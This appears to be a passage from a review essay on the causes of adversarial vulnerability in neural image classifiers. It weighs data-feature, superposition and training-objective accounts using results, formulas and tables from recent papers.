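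Vardi and colleagues proved that every candidate solution has this kind of weakness. They assumed that the inputs have equal length and are nearly perpendicular, that there are few of them relative to the number of dimensions, and that neither class is rare. With m examples in d dimensions, a change of size around √(d/m) flips the network's classification of every example, while a robust network would need a change of around √d. The theorem holds for networks of any width. In experiments on random data, the same kind of change still flipped the classifications with far more examples than the theorem permits.

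That theorem concerns only the training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended it to new inputs and larger training sets. Their data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and each cluster belongs to one class. Training produces a network that classifies new points correctly, but changing them by about √(d/k) makes it misclassify them. Another two-layer network withstands changes of up to √d/8. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example is also robust, so the data do not rule out a robust classifier.

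The same change (added or subtracted, depending on the class) works on almost every input, and on every two-layer network that this kind of training could produce. Networks with the same training bias can therefore share a flaw, which makes transfer between models weaker evidence for the data account than it seemed.

In this case, though, the shared flaw also reflects the data. The attack moves the input along the difference between the two classes' summed cluster centres. That direction predicts the label, so it is a useful non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The data contain both this fragile average and the more robust individual clusters, and the network learns to use the average. But in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, robustness reduced accuracy, whereas here the network could have been robust with almost no loss of accuracy.

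### Reversing the preference

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, traced the problem to the early part of training, when each neuron turns towards a weighted sum of the inputs that activate it. With ReLU, all of those inputs count equally, so the neuron ends up pointing towards the average of its class. They replaced ReLU with a function that multiplies the neuron's response by a power of the cosine of the angle between neuron and input. In the version they tested most, an input 60 degrees away from the neuron's direction counts only a quarter as much as one aligned with it. The neuron then tends to turn towards a single nearby cluster.

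The difference grows with the number of clusters. With 100 cluster centres of length 1, a network built from class averages fails at changes slightly above 0.1, while one built from individual clusters withstands changes up to about 0.7.

In 2024, the claim that training finds these two networks was partly a conjecture. Later work proved it for both networks on simplified data. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved that ReLU networks started from small weights learn the averages. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that the modified network reaches the best possible robustness without training on adversarial examples. Both proofs assume two-layer networks and cluster centers at exact right angles to each other.

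Li and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't require changing the ReLU function. If each training example is labeled with its individual cluster instead of its broad class, the network learns each cluster separately, and the classifier built from it is within a constant factor of the greatest robustness the data allow. They report that finer labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10.

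It is less clear that the same mechanism makes large image classifiers fragile. Min and Vidal trained small networks to sort MNIST digits into odd and even, and the networks with the modified function were more robust and slightly more accurate. But their neurons did not learn individual digits, although under the theory they should have. The modified networks were also more robust at identifying the digits, a task without the hidden clusters that the theory assumes, so something other than the proved mechanism may be contributing to their robustness. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) looks for cluster structure in the representations of pretrained networks, where it may hold approximately even if the raw pixels lack it.

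### Robust learning can need more examples

A classifier can also be fragile because it has estimated good cues too roughly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two classes with bell-shaped distributions around opposite centres. They set the noise so that one training example is enough for 99% accuracy on clean inputs, then asked how many examples a robust classifier needs.

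Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and its class shifts each pixel by 1 in a fixed direction, up or down. Each pixel also has noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that uses a single example as its template is right more than 99.9% of the time, because the errors in the template mostly cancel out across the pixels. But an attacker can make the errors add up by moving every pixel against the template, and a change of 0.5 per pixel makes the classifier wrong almost every time. Averaging 100 examples reduces the noise in the template from 5 to 0.5, and the classifier withstands the same attack.

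Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid needing these extra examples in their setting. For an attack of fixed size ε per pixel, the number of examples needed grows roughly as ε²√d, so images with 100 times as many pixels need about ten times as many examples. In the example above, the attacker shifts each pixel by less than the class does, so a model that estimates the cues well enough can resist the attack. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker shifts each weak cue by twice its average signal, so more data cannot make those cues reliable under attack.

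The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. When every pixel is either −1 or +1, rounding each one back to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example can again be enough for a robust classifier. Adding a layer that does similar rounding greatly reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

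A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 in 2018 withstood attacks on nearly all of its training images but only 47% of test images, although it classified about 87% of clean test images correctly. On a collection of more than 600,000 house-number images, accuracy on clean images levelled off with far fewer training examples than accuracy under attack did. Both results are consistent with a shortage of data, but neither shows that enough data would close the gap.

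### What the two sides concede

Engstrom and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis holds if only some do, because fixing every error in fitting would then still leave the network open to attack. They agree that overfitting and too few samples can make a network vulnerable, and call the squares a neat demonstration of this. Nakkiran agrees that the standard attack finds real features of the data, and says that both kinds of adversarial example exist.

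They differ more on how strongly networks prefer the fragile features. Engstrom and colleagues point to their fixed-class result, in which the fragile signal influenced the network more than the visible object did. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary attacks, he found the same when he limited the overall size of the change (33.2% against 27.3%), but not when he limited the change to each pixel (23.7% against 40.4%). The preference evidently depends on how the attacker makes the images.

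The best remedy for a classifier depends on the cause. Cleaner labels, or stopping training before the network memorises wrong labels, should help in cases like the squares. More examples should help when the network has estimated valid cues too roughly. But extra data would not correct the bias that Frei and colleagues describe, since their theorem also covers very large training sets. A different activation function or finer labels look more promising there. None of these remedies would stop a network trained for accuracy from using a fragile signal that does predict the label.

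## The case that they come from packing many features into few dimensions

A network may also be easy to attack because of how it stores its features. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and many networks need more. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which chooses among the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a final representation of 512 numbers. Some of the directions for those classes have to overlap, and on the packing account, attackers exploit the overlaps.

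### Storing more features than dimensions

Packing features in this way, called superposition, works because a high-dimensional space contains many directions that are almost perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

They trained very small networks to find out when superposition occurs. Each network receives a list x of feature values, multiplies it by a matrix W to squeeze it into fewer numbers, and then tries to restore the original list:

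x′ = ReLU( WᵀWx + b )

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and b is a list of constants. In one case, the network had five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were nearly always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

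Sparse features, which are usually absent, can share dimensions because few are active at once, so they seldom interfere with each other. The ReLU also helps, since adding a slightly negative bias before it turns small false signals into zero.

### How interference adds up

Suppose a layer stores its features along directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, and feature i is active to the extent aᵢ. The representation is then the sum of all the aᵢ · vᵢ. To read feature j, the network projects this sum onto vⱼ, which gives

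reading of j = aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ · ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩

The first term is the feature's own activation. The rest is interference from the other active features, each contributing in proportion to its overlap with j.

Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, half of them positively and half negatively. If a natural image activates ten of them at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and typically shift the reading of feature j by about 0.16. An attacker could instead change each of the 1,000 by 0.02, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering those with a negative one. Each change then adds 0.001 to the reading, so together they raise it by 1, and the network responds as if feature j were fully present.

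Tiny shifts also added up in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, but every weak cue in that task predicted the label. Here, the 1,000 features may be unrelated to feature j except that they share a layer with it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this is why adversarial changes look like noise to people. They add that an attacker can exploit interference in successive layers, so the errors accumulate.

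Suppose a network with only two dimensions must identify which of four classes has the most evidence in the input. It stores the classes as two opposite pairs, with class 1 at (1, 0), class 3 at (−1, 0), class 2 at (0, 1) and class 4 at (0, −1). Its reading for class 1 is therefore the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and its reading for class 2 is the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4.

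| Input | Evidence for classes 1, 2, 3, 4 | Correct answer | Reading for class 1 | Reading for class 2 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00, 0.80, 0, 0 | Class 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Class 1 |
| Altered | 0.93, 0.87, 0.07, 0 | Class 1 | 0.86 | 0.87 | Class 2 |

No piece of evidence changes by more than 0.07, and class 1 still has the most evidence. But the small amount of evidence for class 3 lowers the reading for class 1 just enough that class 2 has the highest reading. With four dimensions, each class could have its own dimension, and every reading would equal the evidence. The network's answer could then change only if the correct answer changed too.

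This network can make mistakes even without an attacker, when strong evidence for opposite classes appears together. If evidence is sparse, this rarely happens, so the network will look accurate in ordinary tests.

### Predicting the attack

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on tasks of this kind. One layer compresses the evidence into a few numbers, and another uses them to compute a score for each class. Because the correct answer follows from the evidence, they could recompute it after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer did not.

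For such a network, the most efficient attack has an exact formula. To move the answer from class s to class t with a change of limited overall size, the attacker should alter the input in the direction

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ( wₜ − wₛ )

where Wₑ is the compressing matrix and wₛ and wₜ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. A change δ moves the compressed representation by Wₑδ, and so widens the gap between the two scores by the product of wₜ − wₛ and Wₑδ. For a δ of fixed length, that product is largest when δ points in the direction given by the formula.

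In the four-class example, the formula gives −1 for classes 1 and 4 and +1 for classes 2 and 3. The altered input in the table follows this pattern, except that the evidence for class 4 was already zero and could not fall.

Projected gradient descent found attacks close to the formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of zero. Adding a ReLU to the scores made no real difference. However, the match is partly built in, because in a linear network the gradient of the gap between two scores is the formula. A search method that uses no gradients reached a similarity of only 0.55 on the largest network.

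Removing the compression is a better test. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts when the network had as many dimensions as classes. They also varied the crowding while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. The table gives the share of inputs the network classified correctly under attack.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
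| Network with five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy under attack drops steeply as classes are added. Even with one class per dimension it falls short of 100%, probably because the figures also count inputs that a network gets wrong without any attack. Crowding may not be the only reason for the drop, since adding classes also tends to narrow the gap between the two classes with the most evidence. The number of dimensions matters too, because at the same level of crowding the larger network is usually more accurate under attack.

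Predicting which attack will work also requires knowing how the network arranges its features, not just how crowded they are. For example, two networks could each store three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 lies at (0.71, −0.71) instead, the same attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than for either of the other classes.

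### How the data determine the arrangement

Features that often occur together, such as fur, ears and eyes, interfere especially often in a crowded layer. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks stored such features at right angles when there was room. With less room, the networks placed them side by side, so that each raised the other's reading. With even less, the networks merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, where the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it.

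In a larger network with two groups of ten correlated features and only ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular, and most of the overlap was between groups. Such a network works well on inputs that activate one group at a time, but an attacker can choose inputs that activate features from both groups at once.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that interference can even help on realistic data. They trained the same kind of network to compress and restore lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. The direction for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas", so the presence of one word raised the reading of the other, which is usually right on real text. In 81% of the held-out passages containing "Beatles", the network restored that word more accurately when given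 the surrounding words too than when given "Beatles" alone.

The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because a month appears more often with its neighbours than with months half a year away. Researchers had already observed such circles in language models, but the standard picture of superposition, in which networks keep overlaps small, did not explain them.

Helpful overlaps were most common when compression was severe or when training included weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. To store 10,000 words and filter out the interference, a network needs a direction of length about 1 for each word, so its squared weights add up to roughly 10,000. If it keeps only the 200 main patterns of co-occurrence, its squared weights add up to 200. Weight decay therefore favours directions that follow the correlations in the data. Overlaps that work well on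 typical combinations of words could mislead a network given an unusual combination, though Prieto and colleagues did not attack these networks.

Stevinson and colleagues linked data to attacks in an experiment with seven classes in two dimensions. They trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data, then tested whether attacks made for one network also worked on the others.

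| Evidence in the training data | Arrangement of the classes | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each class | Differs from network to network | 5% |
| Appears in pairs of classes | Pairs at right angles, the rest free | 33% |
| Appears in neighbouring classes around a ring | Same order around the circle | 98% |

One network's arrangement of directions may be a rotated version of another's, but the best attack is the same for both. It depends only on how the directions overlap, and rotating them all together doesn't change their overlaps.

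In these networks, correlations in the data determine how the features are arranged, and the arrangement determines which small changes to an input fool the network. Networks with the same arrangement share the same weaknesses. The packing account therefore also gives the data a large role. Unlike the claim that attacks transfer because networks learn the same fragile features, it doesn't require the pattern an attacker adds to predict the label.

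The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is therefore a challenge, because new networks learned to classify ordinary photographs from such patterns. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with the target class, and that a new network can learn from those, but they did not test this.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Because nobody has a complete list of the features inside an image classifier, Stevinson and colleagues studied the last layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They compressed the representation into two, three, five or ten numbers just before the last layer.

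For each successful attack, they used the class directions alone to predict which other classes the altered pixels would favour or suppress. They then compared the prediction with the actual effect, leaving out the original class and the target, which an attack affects by design. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also suppressed "horse" and favoured "ship".

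| Dimensions for ten classes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack (2/255 per pixel) | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The more crowded the classes, the better their overlaps predict an attack's side effects. In a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, the correlation between overlaps and side effects fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the bottleneck widened. Its accuracy stayed above 94% at every width, so the poor accuracy of the most crowded transformer doesn't explain the trend. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the transformers' correlation also fell, from 0.61 to 0.34.

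The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the packing account. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten removed four-fifths of the overlap but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues argue that this small change rules out a general loss of capacity as the cause, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell along with clean accuracy as the bottleneck narrowed. Their argument is fair, but the same figures suggest that crowding in the last layer is not the main reason these networks are fragile. The most crowded network even kept a larger share of its correct answers under attack, 20% compared with 15% for the least crowded. Overlap in earlier layers might still matter, but the experiment did not measure it.

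A network can also crowd its classes into a few dimensions even when it has plenty. In transformers with 384 dimensions and no bottleneck, Stevinson and colleagues increased the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

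They warn that ordinary regularisation may therefore create weaknesses by accident. But they show only that the pattern of the attacks changed, not that more attacks succeeded. The effect was also weak at 0.1, the setting they used for their other image classifiers.

In these classifiers, the arrangement seems to depend on which classes are hard for the network to distinguish, so "cat" ends up near "dog". Networks trained from different starting weights developed very similar overlaps. This similarity disappeared when the researchers started from a transformer already trained on millions of ImageNet photographs. After further training, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, the classes were about equally far apart, and their order varied at random from run to run. If attacks transfer between such models, a shared arrangement in the last layer can't be the reason.

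### Intervening in both directions

Gorton and Lewis asked whether changing superposition changes robustness, and vice versa. Their small networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, as in the work of Elhage and colleagues. To control superposition, they trained 30 networks and varied how often features were active in the data, from 10% to 100% of the time.

They measured superposition by adding up the squared weights and dividing by the number of dimensions. Each stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so this roughly counts the features per dimension. This measure is less suitable for other networks, where rescaling the weights can change the count without changing the outputs. They attacked the network by changing each input by up to 10% of the average input's length, to make the restored list as inaccurate as possible.

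Networks with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, but vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but the interference formula may explain it. In a perfect set of opposite pairs, each feature overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has one other feature to exploit instead of many.

The networks also received different data, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make a network harder to attack, because fewer ReLUs are active to pass on a change. If they are right, the experiment understates the effect of superposition.

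To test the opposite direction, they kept sparsity fixed and used adversarial training, weighting clean and attacked inputs equally. These networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would suggest, which again points to the importance of how the features are arranged.

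Nobody can yet directly set or measure the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis studied it indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different attack budgets. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of features allowed per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately.

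They reason that crowded features are harder to separate, so a lower error indicates less superposition, and say they know of no other explanation. But adversarial training might make a layer's activations vary in fewer directions, which could make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. The result is consistent with the packing account but does not measure overlap.

Attacks also activated more of the dictionary's features. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. An attack that works through interference should disturb many features at once, but the autoencoder may also need more features because attacked images produce activations unlike those it was trained on.

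### Counting features after adversarial training

If superposition makes networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction on a wider range of networks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated pᵢ, the share of the total activation that belongs to feature i. The effective number of features is

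F = exp( − sum over i of pᵢ · log pᵢ )

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one feature has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. A layer counts as being in superposition if F exceeds its number of neurons. On small networks with known features, F correlated at 0.94 with the true values.

Adversarial training did not have a consistent effect on F.

| Network and task | Change in effective features |
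|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes of digits or clothing | Rose, up to double |
| Small networks, ten classes | Fell, by up to 60% |
| One hidden layer with 8 units, digits | Fell, however many classes |
| One hidden layer with 512 units, digits | Rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fell, by up to half |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Rose, up to fourfold |

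Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity defends against adversarial attacks by adding features, while one with little to spare has to use fewer. When they reduced the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the number of features in the late layers no longer increased. Some results fit this conclusion less well. In networks with three classes, for example, mild adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it.

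These results contradict the prediction that greater robustness always means fewer features. They are weaker evidence against interference as an explanation. The changes are measured relative to an ordinarily trained network, so a wide layer could double its effective features and still have fewer features than neurons. The count also ignores which directions overlap, and the attacks on small networks depended on those overlaps. F varies with the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons.

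Task difficulty may explain why the increase in late layers seems to conflict with the ResNet18 result of Gorton and Lewis. Their classifiers had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is much harder than distinguishing the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Bereska and colleagues' reasoning implies that a network of that size should lose features when the task is so demanding. This explanation is a guess, because neither group applied its measure to the other's networks.

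### Fragility without crowding

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim that it is necessary. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, every cue has its own coordinate, yet a classifier trained for accuracy is easy to attack. The fragile two-layer network in the example based on Vardi and colleagues' proof has 10,000 neurons in 10,000 dimensions, all at right angles to each other. In both cases, many small changes add up in the output without any features sharing a dimension.

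Network shape provides another test of the packing account. If a narrow layer carries as much information as a wide one, it must pack more into each neuron. Deep, narrow networks should then be easier to attack than shallow, wide ones of the same size and accuracy, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. This counts against the packing account only if each narrow layer holds as many features as a wide one. A deep network might spread its features over more layers, and could then have no more superposition than a shallow one.

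Making networks larger may not remove superposition either. Stevinson and colleagues expect larger models to learn more features too, citing evidence that sparse autoencoders need bigger dictionaries for bigger models. If they are right, a network must give up capacity to become robust, because superposition lets a network of a given size represent far more features than it could otherwise. Gorton and Lewis think this could explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. On the data account, accuracy falls because the network gives up signals that predict the label, and widening the network would not recover them.

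To find out how much of real networks' fragility comes from packing, researchers would have to reduce superposition without changing the data or training objective, then attack the resulting networks. Bereska and colleagues propose doing this with architectures that limit superposition, but have not yet run the experiment.

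## The case that the training objective decides

On the objective account, networks are easy to attack because people train them on tasks where faint hints lower the error. Suppose a texture is slightly more common in pictures of frogs than of trucks, and shifts each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier gains from using it, because many such hints add up to a good guess at the label. A network trained on the same pictures to fill in hidden patches gains almost nothing, because ignoring the texture adds only 0.01² = 0.0001 to its squared error per pixel. The same reasoning applies to proxies. A chest drain is a shortcut for a network that has to diagnose a collapsed lung, but a network that fills in missing parts of X-rays has to reproduce both the drain and the lung.

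### Features that help one objective and not another

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. They used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to rebuild CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. One version of each dataset was meant to contain only robust features, and another only non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each version with four objectives: classification, contrastive learning, masked prediction and diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from images.

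To compare objectives, they froze each trained network, fitted a linear classifier to its representations, and recorded the accuracy U on ordinary test images. The relative usefulness of a set of features g under an objective T is

RU(g, T) = U(g, T) / U(all features, T)

If an objective yields 80% accuracy from the original photographs and 60% from the rebuilt ones, the relative usefulness is 0.75. Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if it helps under every objective, so their final score is the lowest of the four ratios.

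On CIFAR-10, that score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The corresponding ratios from the supervised results of Ilyas and colleagues were 0.854 and 0.823, so the two kinds of feature look about equally useful when only supervised classification is considered. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust features had a relative usefulness of 0.645 for classification but only 0.141 for diffusion. The same row of the table lists 0.074 for contrastive learning but 0.134 as the lowest of the four, so one of these figures must be wrong. Both are far below the 0.672 for robust features.

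The CIFAR-10 result is less extreme than it sounds. The ratio for contrastive learning was 0.433, and a contrastive network classified 78.5% of ordinary images correctly in a separate test. If that baseline applies here, the network trained on non-robust features classified about 34% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The test also disadvantages objectives that don't use labels. The non-robust images of Li and colleagues look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, so a network trained without labels will mostly learn about the visible objects. The linear classifier can succeed only if the representation also contains the faint signal. A low score therefore shows that the network didn't pick up the signal, as the objective account predicts, but not that the signal is missing from the data.

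A further experiment avoids this problem. The researchers extracted fragile features from the self-supervised networks themselves, starting from random noise instead of photographs, and trained new networks on the results. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the fragile features | New network: classification | Contrastive | Masked prediction | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
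| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-prediction network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each objective made the best use of fragile features from networks trained with that objective, though masked prediction led by only half a point. On the same fragile features, contrastive learning reached 60.0% and classification only 18.7%, even though classification had labels to learn from. Evidently, networks don't all find the same fragile features in the same photographs.

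Adversarial examples followed a similar pattern, transferring well among three supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network with the same architecture. If transfer depended only on regularities in the data, the examples should also have transferred well between those last two networks, because they were trained on the same photographs.

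Li and colleagues also attacked the contrastive loss directly. This lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while attacking the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. But a simpler attack, which pushed an image's representation away from its original value, lowered accuracy to 33.2%. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from details of the contrastive procedure, such as the random changes it makes to each image and the other images it uses for comparison.

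The results are hard to attribute to the objective alone because the networks also differed in training and architecture. The contrastive networks trained for 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10 on heavily altered images, and the supervised ones trained for 50 passes on mildly altered images. Masked prediction used a vision transformer, and diffusion used a third architecture.

### The "robust" dataset under other objectives

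Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on their robust dataset produces a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues repeated this with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. When they limited the overall size of the change to 0.5, the classifier got 18.9% right, not far below the original 21.9%. A limit of 4/255 per pixel allows a larger change, up to about 0.87 in overall size for a CIFAR-10 image. With that limit, the classifier got 12.4% right, only about two points below the 14.4% it got under projected gradient descent, a weaker attack.

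The objective mattered more. On another robust dataset, built from a network trained to withstand per-pixel changes, accuracy under the 4/255 attack was 3.5% for classification, 2.7% for masked prediction and 0.2% for contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that robust features in the data don't make a network robust by themselves.

Their results also depended on routine choices within supervised training. Adding all the usual random flips, crops and colour changes raised accuracy under the attack of size 0.5 from 8.2% to 20.8%, while clean accuracy rose only from 77.8% to 82.5%.

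### Must a real feature help every objective?

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should help with many tasks, not just classification, because people use the same features for many purposes. They compare fragile features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training images of one class. A classifier will learn to rely on the mark, although it has nothing to do with the object.

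The comparison doesn't hold for ordinary photographs. A backdoor mark can't help a network classify clean test images, because they don't contain it. The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described did help new networks classify clean images, so they must reflect something in those images.

Taking the worst score across objectives would also exclude features that people clearly use. For example, contrastive learning with recoloured copies of each image encourages a network to ignore colour, so the red of a ripe tomato might not count as a real feature by this standard.

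The results are better evidence about how networks learn than about the world. The fragile signal is in the data, and the objective strongly affects whether a network uses it. This also limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues, who define usefulness in terms of the labels. A feature that is useful in their sense may be of little use for anything but classification.

### Why most comparisons of objectives are hard to interpret

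Researchers often compare a trained classifier and a trained generative model and attribute the differences between them to the objective, but the models usually also differ in training data, size and architecture.

Muttenthaler and colleagues separated some of these factors in their study of the odd-one-out task. A network's accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicted its agreement with people (a correlation of 0.099). Agreement varied substantially among ResNet-50 networks trained with different versions of the classification loss, but it barely changed across architectures trained with the same loss, even though their ImageNet accuracy differed.

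Self-supervised objectives also differed from one another. Networks trained to reorder shuffled image tiles, or to tell how far an image had been rotated, agreed with people much less than the others did. Networks trained with two contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, agreed with people more than those trained with three methods that also compare altered copies of an image but use other losses.

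Models trained on captions or on larger and more varied collections did substantially better than models trained on ImageNet alone. It's unclear how much of the caption models' advantage comes from the captions and how much from the extra photographs. The choice of layer also matters. With the standard classification loss, the final class scores matched people better than the layer before them, but with other losses the earlier layer was often better. A comparison that always uses the same layer could therefore favour one objective by accident.

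A generative objective doesn't guarantee better agreement with people on this task. According to Chang Ortega and colleagues, Linhardt and colleagues found in 2024 that latent diffusion models, which generate images from a compressed code, matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers did.

The best-known evidence for generative training comes from Imagen, a text-to-image model. In 2023, Jaini and colleagues used it as a classifier and found a shape bias of 0.99 and an error consistency with people of 0.31, the highest at the time. They suggested that the generative objective or the noise used in diffusion training might be responsible. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* offers a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail.

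The researchers removed the same detail from the inputs of OpenCLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions. They didn't retrain it.

| Model | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
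| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

With blurring, OpenCLIP surpassed Imagen on error consistency (κ) and reached the human level of shape bias. Most of the other models tested also improved. Part of OpenCLIP's gain in error consistency may have come from its accuracy falling to exactly the human level, which raises the highest κ it could reach.

They think blurring helps because people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision picks up little fine detail in that time. When they filtered the images using measurements of human sensitivity to detail instead of a simple blur, error consistency was almost as high, at 0.365.

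OpenCLIP's weights were the same throughout, so these scores can change a lot without any change in what a network has learned. The experiment doesn't prove that Imagen's objective contributes nothing. A direct test would be to run Imagen on full-size pictures and see whether its advantage disappears.

### One network, eleven mixtures

Chang Ortega and colleagues wanted a comparison in which only the objective changes. They used joint energy-based models, which treat the scores of an ordinary classifier as a model of the images too. If f(x)[y] is the score the network gives to class y for image x, then

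p(y | x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / sum over all classes y′ of exp(f(x)[y′])

p(x) = ( sum over all classes y of exp(f(x)[y]) ) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. Suppose that, with two classes, one image gets scores of 5 and 1 and another gets 2 and −2. The classifier is equally confident about both, because the gap is 4 each time. But the first image is e³, or about 20, times as probable under the model. Ordinary classification ignores this overall level of the scores, and generative training uses it.

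Nobody can calculate Z for realistic images, so training relies on samples. The network adjusts a stored image over 20 steps to make it more probable, adding a little random noise at each step. Training then raises the overall scores of real photographs and lowers those of the generated images.

The full objective, which training maximises, is

L = α · ( ‖∇L_D‖ / ‖∇L_G‖ ) · L_G + (1 − α) · L_D

where L_D is the average of log p(y | x) and L_G the average of log p(x). At α = 0 the network only learns to classify, and at α = 1 it only models the images. The ratio in brackets rescales the generative part so that its gradient is as large as the other one. Without it, if the generative gradient were 100 times larger, α = 0.5 would in practice mean almost purely generative training.

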